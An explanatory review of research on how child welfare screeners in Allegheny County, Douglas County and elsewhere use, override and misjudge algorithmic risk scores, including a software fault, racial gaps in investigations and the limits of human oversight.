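But a high risk of injury does not mean that a child protection investigation is the right response. The county wondered whether to direct these teenagers to support outside the child welfare system. Under a mandatory threshold, agencies would have to investigate anyway, in some places even when the allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills calculated how a mandatory threshold would have performed and concluded that Colorado's teams probably did better with the score and their discretion than they would have under such a rule.

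## What do workers know that the model does not?

Discretion is useful only if workers have relevant information that the score leaves out. Workers at a child abuse hotline usually do, but the model also uses far more of a family's records than they have time to weigh. The model in Douglas County, Colorado, combines 460 predictors. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that the county's screening teams spent about 12 minutes on an average referral, including three on the family's history. Some histories are long, and one worker mentioned a referral with 29 "priors".

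| Information | Douglas County model | Allegheny model | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past contact with child welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as time allows |
| Parents' criminal records | No | Some | Yes |
| The current allegation | No | Broad category only | The caller's full account |
| Who is calling, and why | No | No | Often |
| Recent changes, such as a separation or a relapse | No | Only if they leave a record | If the caller mentions them |

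Facts the model lacks can push a decision either way. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes an Allegheny referral that seemed to score high mainly because the calculation included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. Another referral scored low, but the caller raised concerns about a visiting relative. The model had no information about the visit, and staff screened the referral in.

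### One score, two families

Suppose two Allegheny referrals score 15, so no default applies. Each concerns a seven-year-old whose family has four earlier referrals, and the screener has put both allegations in the same category.

The first caller is a grandmother who is fighting the child's mother for custody. She has made the same allegation twice this year, and investigators found nothing either time. The second caller is a school nurse who has seen a fresh mark on a girl's back. The girl said her mother's new boyfriend, who moved in last week, had hit her. The county has no records on him.

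Say that a visit would uncover serious harm in 10% of families with this score and this category of allegation, which is odds of 1 to 9. The screener can update those odds with what the caller said:

new odds = old odds × (how common such details are where there is serious harm ÷ how common they are where there is none)

If details like the grandmother's are a third as common in families with serious harm as in other families, the odds fall to 1 to 27, or a chance of about 4%. If details like the nurse's are five times as common, the odds rise to 5 to 9, or 36%. A supervisor who investigates whenever the chance is above 10% would close the first referral and investigate the second.

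The calculation works only if the screener adjusts for information that is not already in the score. The four earlier referrals are in the score, so raising the estimate because of them would count them twice. The grandmother's motive is new information, because the model counts her calls but has no data on why she made them. A worker therefore needs to know roughly what went into a score to use it well.

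The worker also has to judge the caller correctly. In Douglas County, teams trusted police officers and healthcare workers but repeatedly doubted young children and divorcing adults. A parent in a custody dispute has a motive to lie but may also be the first to notice real harm. Eiermann and colleagues did not test whether the teams' doubts were justified.

### What the transcripts show

Most research on how workers use scores relies on interviews or on records of the final decision. Eiermann and colleagues had transcripts of the workers' discussions. Douglas County had just introduced its tool and was randomly assigning teams to see the score or not. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 referrals. The researchers grouped workers' remarks into themes without fixing the categories in advance. They did this twice, independently, and settled disagreements through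 written memos.

Teams read the family's history, then the new report, and formed an initial view before looking at the score. When the score matched their view, they said it "sounds about right" and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision.

Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the 1-to-20 scale. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores "useless". This is understandable when the only choices are to investigate or not, but a score in the middle of the scale does not indicate a medium risk. In Douglas County, a score below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal within two years, and even a 20 meant only a 35% chance. The screen showed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the scores.

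When the score surprised them, workers looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to history or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns about substance use were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. On another referral with a score of 19, for suspected neglect, a worker pointed out that the boy was not malnourished, had soap "even if it's small pieces", and "eventually made it home from school that day".

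Some of these objections were sound. The model did leave out the new allegation, and a parent who has started driving drunk with a child in the car is a different case from a parent who drinks. Other objections were mistaken because workers often explained scores by parents' criminal records, which the Douglas County model did not use. One worker, for example, guessed that a score was low because the family's history contained only one drink-driving charge.

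The workers also discounted scores selectively. A model that leaves out the current allegation does so on every referral, including those where its score matches the team's judgment. If the omission is a reason to discount a score of 19 when the team wants to close a referral, it is equally a reason to discount a score of 2.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals on which a high score changed the decision. The team had planned to screen out both. The first was an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a worker returned to some lacerations that might have come from scratching, though nobody had been able to rule out abuse. The second was an allegation of sexual abuse, which was to be screened out because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said, "I don't feel comfortable", and the team alerted the colleagues handling the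 open referral and proposed a joint investigation. In both cases the score prompted the team to reconsider evidence it already had, which is probably the best use of a score that doesn't take the allegation into account.

The researchers also tested whether higher-scoring referrals were more likely to be screened in, and found no significant association (p = 0.72). They take this as further evidence that scores rarely changed minds. The evidence is weak, because even a team that never saw the scores would investigate more high-scoring families if it and the model were picking up the same risks. The result fits better with the team and the model picking up different risks. The estimate is also imprecise, since the study's margin of error for a ten-point increase in score runs from about 60% lower odds of investigation to about 80% higher.

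The recordings came from one county where the tool was still new, and the workers knew that researchers would study what they said. The order of the meeting may also have mattered, since a team that has just agreed on a decision may want to defend it. However, workers did not seem to resent the tool or see it as a threat to their authority.

### Guessing what goes into the score

Kawakami and colleagues visited Allegheny County when the AFST had been in use there for about five years. They spent roughly 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

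Most of these workers knew very little about how the score worked. They remembered some training, years earlier, on how to run it and read it, but few recalled being told which facts it used or how much each one counted. The county publishes detailed documents about the model but told its staff little, because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

Staff worked out for themselves how the score behaved. Screeners would look through a family's history and "gamble on what this score's gonna be". Some ran the score with and without a particular relative to see how much it changed. They became fairly good at predicting it, and many of their beliefs were right, including that past referrals and younger victims raise the score. But some thought that receiving public benefits still raised it, although the county had removed those records in 2018. Many thought that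 adding anyone to a referral raised it, although the model gives the number of children a negative weight. One screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference, then added new allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old truancy case, and the score went up.

Mistakes like these can lead to bad overrides. A supervisor who thinks a score is high because the mother receives benefits may discount it for a reason that no longer applies. A screener who thinks the allegation isn't in the score may count it twice. Some confusion had other causes: one supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 when nothing in the referral seemed to have changed. (The county later found that it had miscalculated some scores.)

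Secrecy did not entirely prevent manipulation either. The allegation category is one of the few inputs that depend on a screener's judgement, and one worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when they might raise the score unfairly.

Several Allegheny workers said the score never changed their recommendations. But one of them changed a recommendation in front of the researchers, from screening out to screening in, after seeing a high score that was still too low to trigger the default. "I have to recommend it," the screener said. Staff knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode the high-risk protocol, and some admitted agreeing with scores against their own judgement. Allegheny's workers may therefore have deferred to the score more than Douglas County's did, without trusting it more.

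### Safe this week, removed within two years

Workers and the model can also disagree because they assess different risks. Allegheny's screeners mostly consider whether a child is in danger now, while the score estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years. When the researchers suggested this to five workers in a companion study, all five agreed that the model was predicting a different kind of risk from the one they assessed.

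Take a 15-year-old with a long record whose school has reported him for truancy, and a toddler whose violent uncle is staying for the week. Suppose the figures are as follows:

| | Serious harm this month | Removal within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager | 2% | 40% |
| Toddler | 25% | 4% |

The toddler's parents will probably send the uncle away once they learn what he has done, so removal is unlikely. The model is therefore correct to rank the teenager higher, since it predicts removal, but the screener is also correct to rank the toddler higher, based on the current danger. If the county screens out the teenager and a court removes him 18 months later, that does not show that the screener misjudged the danger at the time.

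A child can also be removed because of events that have little to do with the original call. One supervisor gave the example of a single mother who dies, and suggested judging decisions only by what happens in the next 90 days. A screener pointed out that the agency's involvement itself raises the chance of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children".

The county chose the two-year horizon to make staff think beyond the latest allegation. In 2018 a deputy director attributed screeners' focus on immediate danger to their distrust of the score. Kawakami and colleagues found that distrust was only part of the explanation. Some workers thought long-term risk was not a proper basis for a screening decision. Others were willing to consider it, but nobody had told them how to weigh it against immediate safety.

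The county has a good argument for looking further ahead, because a family can be the subject of years of reports that each seem minor. But the agency has to decide whether an investigation would help, and neither a high chance of removal nor a frightening allegation settles that. The agency could at least say which risk should govern which decision. Immediate danger might determine whether someone visits today, and long-term risk might determine whether the agency offers the family voluntary support.

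The mismatch also affects research. When a study uses later removals to compare workers' accuracy with the model's, it tests how well the workers predict removals, which they were not trying to do.

### When a form has no room for what workers know

Later in a case, workers sometimes deal with a gap in a tool by changing what they enter. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena et al., 2021) describes a Midwestern foster care and family services agency whose staff had to use Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), an assessment of a foster child's behaviour and needs. CANS began as a way for professionals to share information about a child, but the state now also uses it to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care, and to set foster parents' pay. Of the 20 staff interviewed, 80% said CANS had taken away their control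 over decisions about their assigned children.

Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, continued the fieldwork in the same child welfare system, observing 80 meetings over two years. One child they heard about became severely ill every holiday season, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. CANS covers only the past 30 days and could not reflect a crisis that everyone knew was coming, so the workers edited the scores in advance.

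Workers had other reasons to edit the scores. Foster parents are paid less as a child improves, which penalises those who do well, and some pressed for higher scores to protect their income. Experienced staff taught newcomers how to raise a score without attracting attention. These edits make the record less accurate, as altered SDM forms do, and Saxena and Guha report that some children ended up in services they did not need.

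The agency had a second tool that staff liked much better. It scores seven areas, such as a child's relationships and the caregivers' capacity, and tracks how they change instead of recommending a placement or a payment. Staff fill it in at meetings where experienced colleagues discuss the case, and only one person needs to know the scoring rules. Workers have little reason to falsify the scores because no decision depends on them. But the agency also invested heavily in training, supervision and meeting time, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the tool. The evidence for better outcomes also comes mostly from what staff said.

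One response is to give the model the workers' notes. Language models can read a call summary, which the statistical models in Allegheny and Colorado do not. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, advise against using such notes to predict maltreatment. They found that the notes contain information missing from administrative data, including how a family's risks change over time and how the agency's demands add to them. But the notes also carry the biases of the people who wrote them.

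### Do explanations and training help?

Workers want explanations. In the companion study, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, discussed ten possible changes to the AFST with 12 of Allegheny's screeners and supervisors, though time limits meant that not everyone saw every design. Reactions to five of them were:

| Design | Workers asked | Thought it would help at least somewhat |
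|---|---|---|
| Choose which facts or people the score includes | 8 | 8 |
| Show factors the worker may have missed | 7 | 6 |
| Show factors the score did and did not use | 8 | 6 |
| Show outcomes of similar past cases | 9 | 6 |
| Give feedback on the worker's own past decisions | 6 | 4 |

The most popular design would let a screener recalculate the score without a father who has no contact with the child. This would also make the score easier to manipulate. The workers saw this problem and suggested that supervisors see both the original and adjusted scores, with a written reason for the change.

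Reactions to the past cases were more divided than the table suggests. One supervisor objected, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." Others worried that showing old outcomes would entrench old biases. A graph of the score's statistical uncertainty confused some workers, but they were more receptive to a warning that a case was unusual or had data missing. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioural health problems whose score was low. The child had received treatment in another county, so the records were missing. Staff screened the referral in.

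*Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) describes a separate project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that built a visual tool to explain predictions to child welfare screeners. According to Healthcare IT News, more than 90% of the screeners found the case-specific details useful, and these details generally increased their trust in the model. These screeners, too, disliked comparisons with past cases.

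Neither project showed that explanations lead to better decisions. More trust helps only if workers trusted the score too little, and several laboratory experiments have found that explanations can make people follow an algorithm even when it is badly wrong. A list of factors can also mislead. In the AFST, the number of children has a negative weight, so a larger number goes with a slightly lower estimate once the model has taken its other variables into account, but this does not mean that having more siblings protects a child.

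Similarly, workers clearly need more training, but these studies don't show how much it would change. Douglas County gave everyone three hours of training and told them that the score left out the current referral. Workers remembered that, but some admitted they had not read the materials, and many did not know which records the model used. *Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare*, a study of two county agencies, found that how useful staff thought a tool was also depended on how the agency introduced it, how complex it was and how well people communicated internally.

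An easy first step would be to show, beside the score, a short list of the main kinds of information the model does not use. Workers would not have to interpret any weights, and the list would do little to help them manipulate the score. In Douglas County, such a list might have stopped teams from attributing a surprising score to criminal records that the model never used.

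## Can screeners tell when a score is wrong?

A list of what the model leaves out would help workers judge its scores. To measure how well they already judge them, researchers need referrals whose scores they know to be wrong. Planting false scores in live cases would be unethical, but Allegheny County produced thousands of wrong scores by accident.

### The fault

When a screener ran the first version of the AFST, the software queried the county's databases for facts about the family. Some queries returned zero when the true figure was higher, so the calculation left out part of a family's history. The fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch, and screeners did not know about it.

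De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the fault as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that resembles a trial. For each referral, they compared the score the screener saw with a corrected score that the model later produced from repaired inputs. They excluded referrals on which staff saw no score or had no choice, such as those the county must investigate by law. They then compared decisions on the remaining 11,802 referrals, from August 2016 to December 2017, with decisions from the 19 months before the launch.

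Staff screened in about 45% of referrals in both periods, probably because the county investigates as many as it has the staff for, but they chose different referrals. The share screened in rose from 58% to 71% among referrals whose corrected score called for the "mandatory" label, which only a supervisor could set aside, and fell among those with low and moderate scores. The tool therefore influenced decisions, so wrong scores could do harm.

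| Referrals | Screened in | Screened out |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% | 34% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% | 43% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% | Just over 40% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% | About 70% |

The last two rows differ because staff did not simply follow the scores on the screen. They investigated referrals with understated scores about twice as often as other referrals showing the same score. They also screened in around 30% of referrals showing the lowest scores, but very few of those whose corrected scores were that low. Even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points below the corrected one, staff investigated high-risk referrals as often as those with the mandatory label.

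Screeners were much less successful at catching overstated scores. Over most of the range, they treated a score that was too high much like a correct one, and they screened out noticeably more of the overstated referrals only at the top of the scale. One reason may be that a screener can catch a score that is too low by finding something alarming in the family's history, but can catch one that is too high only by noticing that nothing in the history explains it.

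### What the fault can and cannot test

Throughout this period, screeners could still open the correct records. A mother might have four earlier referrals that the query missed, so that she scores 12 instead of 17. A screener who opens her file, reads about the referrals and recommends an investigation makes up for the fault without needing to notice that the score is wrong. A screener who never looked at the score would do just as well on this test.

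A sound model can also make a wrong prediction from correct inputs, for instance when the county has no records on a mother's violent new boyfriend. Screeners would not find that mistake by opening the family's file. The study does not show how often they catch such errors, which will remain after a county repairs its software.

The study also uses the model's own corrected score as its main standard of what was right. As a second check, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what happened after staff screened a referral in. Among investigated referrals with shown scores of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those with understated scores, against 15% of the others. This is better evidence that the extra investigations were worthwhile, because investigators do not see the score, although they do see much of the same family history as the screeners.

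A smaller problem is that some inputs changed for ordinary reasons. For example, the county might name a different alleged perpetrator after the screener ran the score. The researchers think such changes affected scores less than the false zeros did. But an investigation can add new facts to the record, and a corrected score that included them would make the screener look more perceptive than she was.

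It is also unclear whether showing workers more information would have helped. The AFST showed a score without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if it had listed those facts, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

### Missing labels and mistaken ones

In 2022 De-Arteaga and colleagues returned to the fault with a more careful statistical analysis of 10,946 referrals from the same period. Only 22% of them had shown the correct score. The score was too low on 53% and too high on 24%. The fault had an even larger effect on the mandatory label:

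| | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score called for the label | 891 | 1,958 |
| Corrected score did not | 41 | 8,056 |

The label was missing from 69% of the referrals that should have had it. Most of these referrals still had fairly high scores, and staff screened them in about as often as those that correctly had the label.

The 41 mistaken labels are a very small sample. If the 2020 study had about as many, its 57% screen-in rate for those referrals has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. The 66% rate for all labelled referrals is well within that margin, so the difference is weak evidence that supervisors could recognise a mistaken label.

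The 2022 analysis estimates how each kind of error changed the chance *p* that staff would screen a referral in. Leaving out the terms that compare the periods before and after the launch, the model is roughly

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × corrected score + *c* × (score too low) + *d* × (score too high) + *e* × (label shown by mistake) + *f* × (label missing by mistake) + …

Each bracket equals 1 if its description fits the referral and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms account for the month, the screener and the type of allegation.

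If screeners followed the displayed score, *c* would be negative, because an understated score would make a referral look safer than others with the same corrected score. If they fully compensated for the error, *c* would be zero. The estimate was +0.53, enough to raise a 50% chance of investigation to 63%. Screeners are unlikely to have corrected an error by more than its full size, so the referrals with understated scores were probably riskier in ways the corrected score did not capture. The fault did not affect referrals at random, and the researchers could partly predict its effect from other facts about a referral. Some of the gap between 60% and 30% in the first study may therefore reflect more worrying calls rather than screeners' skill at recognizing a wrong score.

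For mistaken labels, *d* + *e* was about 0.9. If a referral with a correct score and no label had a 50% chance of investigation, a similar referral with a mistaken label would have a 71% chance. When staff investigated the mislabelled referrals, the county was less likely to provide services or reopen an earlier case. Both results suggest automation bias, but with so few referrals, neither met the study's strict threshold for statistical significance.

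This is compatible with the earlier finding that supervisors overrode 43% of mistaken labels and 34% of labels overall. They may have been somewhat more sceptical of mistaken labels but still investigated families they would otherwise have left alone.

### Does experience help?

Many screeners in these studies had learned the job before the AFST launched, so they were used to reading a family's records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared three groups among Allegheny's 76 screeners between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after. Sixteen junior screeners had started after the launch and each handled at least 300. The other 49, mostly temporary staff,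 took a quarter of the referrals.

Senior screeners' referrals were more likely to end in an investigation than junior screeners' referrals. At a score of 13, about the average, the estimated difference was 6 percentage points after adjusting for the supervisor and the recorded details of the referral. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complicated cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the difference.

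Juniors' decisions followed the score more closely than seniors' did. Each extra point on the 1-to-20 scale went with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in juniors' screen-in rate, against 0.8 for seniors. Juniors may have relied on the score more because they had never worked without it, although temporary staff followed it no more closely than seniors did.

Yet experience made no clear difference to how screeners handled the fault. Among referrals without the mandatory label, seniors screened in those with understated scores at a rate 14 percentage points higher than those with correct scores of the same size. The difference was 15 points for juniors and 14 for temporary staff. This is reassuring for an agency with high turnover, but it doesn't show that newcomers can manage alone, because supervisors, whose experience the study did not measure, may have caught errors that junior screeners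 missed.

The study also reports that staff overrode 37% of mandatory labels between December 2016 and July 2018 by screening out the referrals, a rate close to the 34% in the 2020 study.

### Race at equal scores

While the fault lasted, Allegheny was 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about Black children than one about white children with the same shown score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault accounted for nearly all of this gap, which fell to 0.2 points after they adjusted for whether each score was too high, too low or correct. White children's scores were more often too high, so white and Black children with the same shown score did not, on average, have the same corrected score.

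But the fault cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap at equal scores was 5.5 points in the eleven months after the county fixed it. That gap shrank to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, after the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor and details of the referral. These details included the allegations, the family members' ages and whether the law required the caller to report.

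Cheng and Chouldechova conclude that race was not directly associated with screening decisions, but they acknowledge that it can affect decisions through other channels and that they may have underestimated its effect. If callers or screeners describe similar behaviour as a more serious allegation when the family is Black, adjusting for the allegation will hide the difference.

### Is discretion a safeguard?

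Agencies often point to workers' discretion when critics say that a tool makes mistakes. Green (2022) objects in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that agencies rarely have evidence that discretion works. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. All ten documents on American risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare emphasised discretion. Allegheny's Department of Human Services expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion.

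Green argues that people are generally bad at deciding when to override an algorithm. In several American jurisdictions, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and detained more people as a result. He also finds it contradictory for an agency to adopt a tool because it predicts better than its staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions. If a tool needs frequent overrides, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. Otherwise the promise of human oversight makes a poor tool seem safe, and lets managers and vendors blame frontline workers when something goes wrong.

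The Allegheny studies are a partial answer because they cover trained workers making real decisions about children, whereas much of the evidence against human oversight comes from experiments or other fields. Green gives the 2020 study only half a sentence before citing research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse. Allegheny's staff did not blindly follow wrong scores, and their discretion probably led to investigations that would not have happened on the faulty scores alone.

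The studies support discretion mainly as a way to avoid missing a child in danger. They offer much less evidence that it protects families from needless investigation, since staff seldom caught scores that were too high and may have deferred to mistaken labels. The studies also appeared years after the tool's launch. Green wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they start using a tool. A county could gather such evidence by planting errors in old referrals and checking whether staff catch them, although De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when no real child is involved.

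Staff also worked around the fault for two and a half years without knowing it was there. A screener who overrides one low score cannot tell that thousands of others are too low. Only someone looking across many referrals could see that, for example by checking whether investigators keep finding serious problems in families with low scores. A review limited to overrides of the high-risk default would miss referrals that should have been labeled high-risk but weren't.

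### The death of a girl in Mie Prefecture

A case in Japan at first seemed to show what happens when officials trust a wrong score. In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in the city of Tsu, and police arrested her mother. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Mie Prefecture had earlier decided, based on an AI assessment, not to take the girl into temporary custody. Field tests of the system began in Mie in July 2019, according to *Development of Child Abuse Response and Decision Making Support System Employing AI* (2021), published by AIST, the national research institute that developed the system. It draws on about 13,000 past cases and shows how often officials took the child into custody in similar ones. Fox News reported that the figure for this girl was 39%.

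The official inquiry reached a different conclusion about the AI than the early press reports did, and its evidence is stronger. Mie Prefecture's *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (2024), the report of a committee that reviews deaths from child abuse, found that officials had hardly used the AI's result. The result normally arrived the next day, and login records showed no sign that the caseworker or managers had looked at it on the day of the case.

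The inquiry found serious failures in the ordinary casework. In February 2022 the girl's nursery reported bruises on her cheeks and ears, and she said that her mother hurt her. Officials spoke to the mother first, and only at the front door. They ticked "no" on the risk form for items they had not checked. The girl stopped attending nursery in July 2022, and the child guidance centre responsible for her case did not visit her in the ten months before she died.

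The false answers on the form could also have affected the 39% figure, because the system uses the form to find similar cases. Each unverified "no" would have made the girl's case resemble milder ones, so the figure may have been too low. Allegheny's screeners could compensate for faulty scores because the underlying records were right, but in Mie the record itself was wrong, and only a proper visit could have corrected it.

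Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*, reported that Japan's national child welfare authority had delayed launching a tool to help local centres decide whether to remove a child. The tool was wrong in about 60% of test cases. With an error rate that high, delaying the tool was safer than relying on caseworkers to override it. The authority still intended to pursue AI for reducing administrative work.

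## Do overrides narrow or widen racial gaps?

Overrides in Allegheny County have kept the racial gap in investigations much smaller than it would be if screening decisions followed the AFST score alone. The gap is the percentage-point difference between the screen-in rates for Black and white children. But decisions have never been based on the score alone, and before August 2016 staff had no score at all. Estimates of how much the gap has narrowed since that earlier period range from less than one point to about three.

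Much of the dispute about race and the AFST arises because people make different comparisons among workers alone, the score alone, and workers with the score. Some compare the score alone with workers using it, and conclude that workers make a biased algorithm fairer. The tool's developers compare workers' decisions before and after it was introduced, and conclude that it reduced the workers' bias. Both conclusions can be true of the same county, because workers using the score may be fairer than either workers or the score alone.

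### If the score alone decided

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated algorithm-only decisions, the decisions that would follow if nobody could override the score. Under their rule, the county would investigate every child in the tool's high-risk category and no others. They applied the rule to referrals the county was free to screen out.

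Ten days before the conference where they were to present this work, the county warned them that their data gave some children more than one identification number, and recommended a different way to exclude families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the analysis with new data from the county. This reduced the number of child records after the launch from 51,750 to 35,697. The corrected results were:

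| | Workers alone (2015–16) | Workers with the score (2016–18) | Score alone (2016–18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children screened in | 50.5% | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| White children screened in | 42.7% | 43.1% | 50.0% |
| Gap | 7.8 points | 7.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Ratio | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.36 |

Workers who had the score therefore produced a racial gap 10.8 points smaller than the score alone would have. In the original analysis, the difference was 11 points.

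The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the score alone was more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%, when judged on the outcomes the AFST predicts. In the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate.

Under the score-alone rule, the county would also have investigated more children, about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% when workers had the score. Investigating more children can widen a gap in percentage points even if the ratio stays the same. But the ratio is also larger under the score-alone rule, and a stricter rule doesn't remove the difference. If the county had investigated only children whose scores called for the "mandatory" label, it would have screened in 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white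 children, a gap of 11.7 points and a ratio of 1.56. It would also have investigated far fewer children than workers did.

A rough calculation can hold the number of investigations constant. Suppose the county investigated every child with a mandatory-level score and a random 61% of the other high-risk children, for the same total that workers investigated. It would screen in 54% of Black children and 39% of white children, a gap of 15.5 points. So only about 2 of the 10.8 points come from workers investigating fewer children. The rest come from which children they chose. They investigated about 690 fewer Black children and 690 more white children than this rule would have.

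Not all of those choices were overrides. The researchers used the scores that the AFST should have shown, but the decisions date from the period of the software fault, when staff often saw a different number. A supervisor who closed a referral with a corrected score of 19 may have seen a 13. The fault may therefore account for some of the 10.8 points, and the analysis doesn't separate its effect from that of deliberate overrides.

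### Why the gap shrinks

The racial gap can shrink even if workers don't notice or correct any bias in the scores. Black children in the county have higher scores on average, so staff who follow the scores less closely will tend to treat the two groups more alike. If staff screened in 63% of high-risk children and 23% of all others, regardless of race, they would screen in 50.2% of Black children and 43.0% of white children, almost exactly the real figures. Staff could produce the same result by choosing children at random within each risk group at those rates, and choosing at random without regard to risk would eliminate the gap.

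In a 2022 analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly found that the racial gap was substantially smaller when workers made the decisions than it would have been with the algorithm alone, but that workers did not override scores more readily for one race than for the other. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to decisions based on something other than the score. They had too few referrals to test whether workers handled wrong scores differently by race. They also found that introducing the tool had not significantly changed the gap.

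Workers can have good reasons, unrelated to race, for disregarding a score. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. For this worker, a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Because criminal justice history correlates with race, ignoring old convictions could unintentionally narrow the racial gap.

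Following the scores more closely narrows the gap between Black and white children with the same score, because they more often get the same decision. But it widens the overall gap, because a larger share of Black children have high scores. If every decision followed the score alone, the gap at equal scores would be zero and the overall gap would be 17.9 points.

### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the score-alone comparison as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the AFST to work without people. They compared workers with the score against workers alone instead, using 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. About half named at least one Black child, and they counted these as Black referrals. In simplified form, they fitted

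screened in = *a* + *b* × Black + *c* × after + *d* × (Black × after) + …

where "Black" and "after" are each either 1 or 0. The gap before the tool is *b*, and *d* is the change in the gap once the tool arrived. They estimated *b* at 10.9 points and *d* at −3.3, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. That leaves a gap of 7.6 points. After they adjusted for the score, the allegations, the type of caller and the number and ages of the children, the gap was smaller to begin with, at 6.4 points, and fell by 3.1.

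The racial gap in investigations changed most among referrals with scores of 18 to 20. Before the tool, staff were 9.2 percentage points more likely to investigate one of these referrals if it involved a Black child. This gap fell by 6.0 points. The likely reason is the high-risk default, which raised screen-in rates for high-scoring families overall, but most for white families because staff had been closing more of their referrals. Making overrides harder seems to have narrowed the gap among these families.

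Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, two of the three authors, built the AFST under contract and still work with the county. Both also have interests in Social Data Analytics, a company that does similar consulting work. They disclose these ties in the article. The ties are a reason to look carefully at the assumptions behind the results, though they don't make the results wrong.

### Was the gap already closing?

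The before-and-after design assumes that, without the tool, screen-in rates for Black and white children would have moved in parallel. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, give some reason to doubt this. They estimate that from January 2015 to July 2016, the screen-in rate fell by 0.67 percentage points a month for Black children and 0.22 points a month for white children. Their fitted trends show the gap shrinking from about 13 points to about 5 before the tool was introduced. Afterwards both rates were almost flat, with an average gap of 7.4 points.

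Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in their longer series, but they too report an unusually small gap in the second quarter of 2016, just before the tool launched. If that quarter alone is used as the baseline, the tool appears to have had no effect. They also found that the overall gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then rebounded.

The result for high-scoring referrals is more robust. The racial gap among these referrals stayed lower in later years, and an existing trend could explain this only if it had affected high-scoring referrals more than others. The high-risk default is also an obvious mechanism.

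Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several other screening changes that coincided with the tool's introduction, although Rittenhouse and colleagues know of none timed to coincide with it. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began making recommendations. The county had required a home visit before staff could close a referral involving a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. It also began requiring a visit to any family with four or more referrals in two years and no investigation. These changes could have affected Black and white families differently, so the estimates reflect the combined effect of the tool and the other changes.

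The tool was also faulty for most of the period after the launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that most of the scores they checked were wrong. A working tool might have had a different effect on the gap.

### The gap in removals

Rittenhouse and colleagues also studied how often a child was removed from home within three months of a referral. Investigators don't see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they investigate. The researchers used CPS referrals, where the score plays no part, as a comparison group. If something other than the tool had narrowed the racial gap in removals across the agency, the gap should have narrowed among CPS referrals too.

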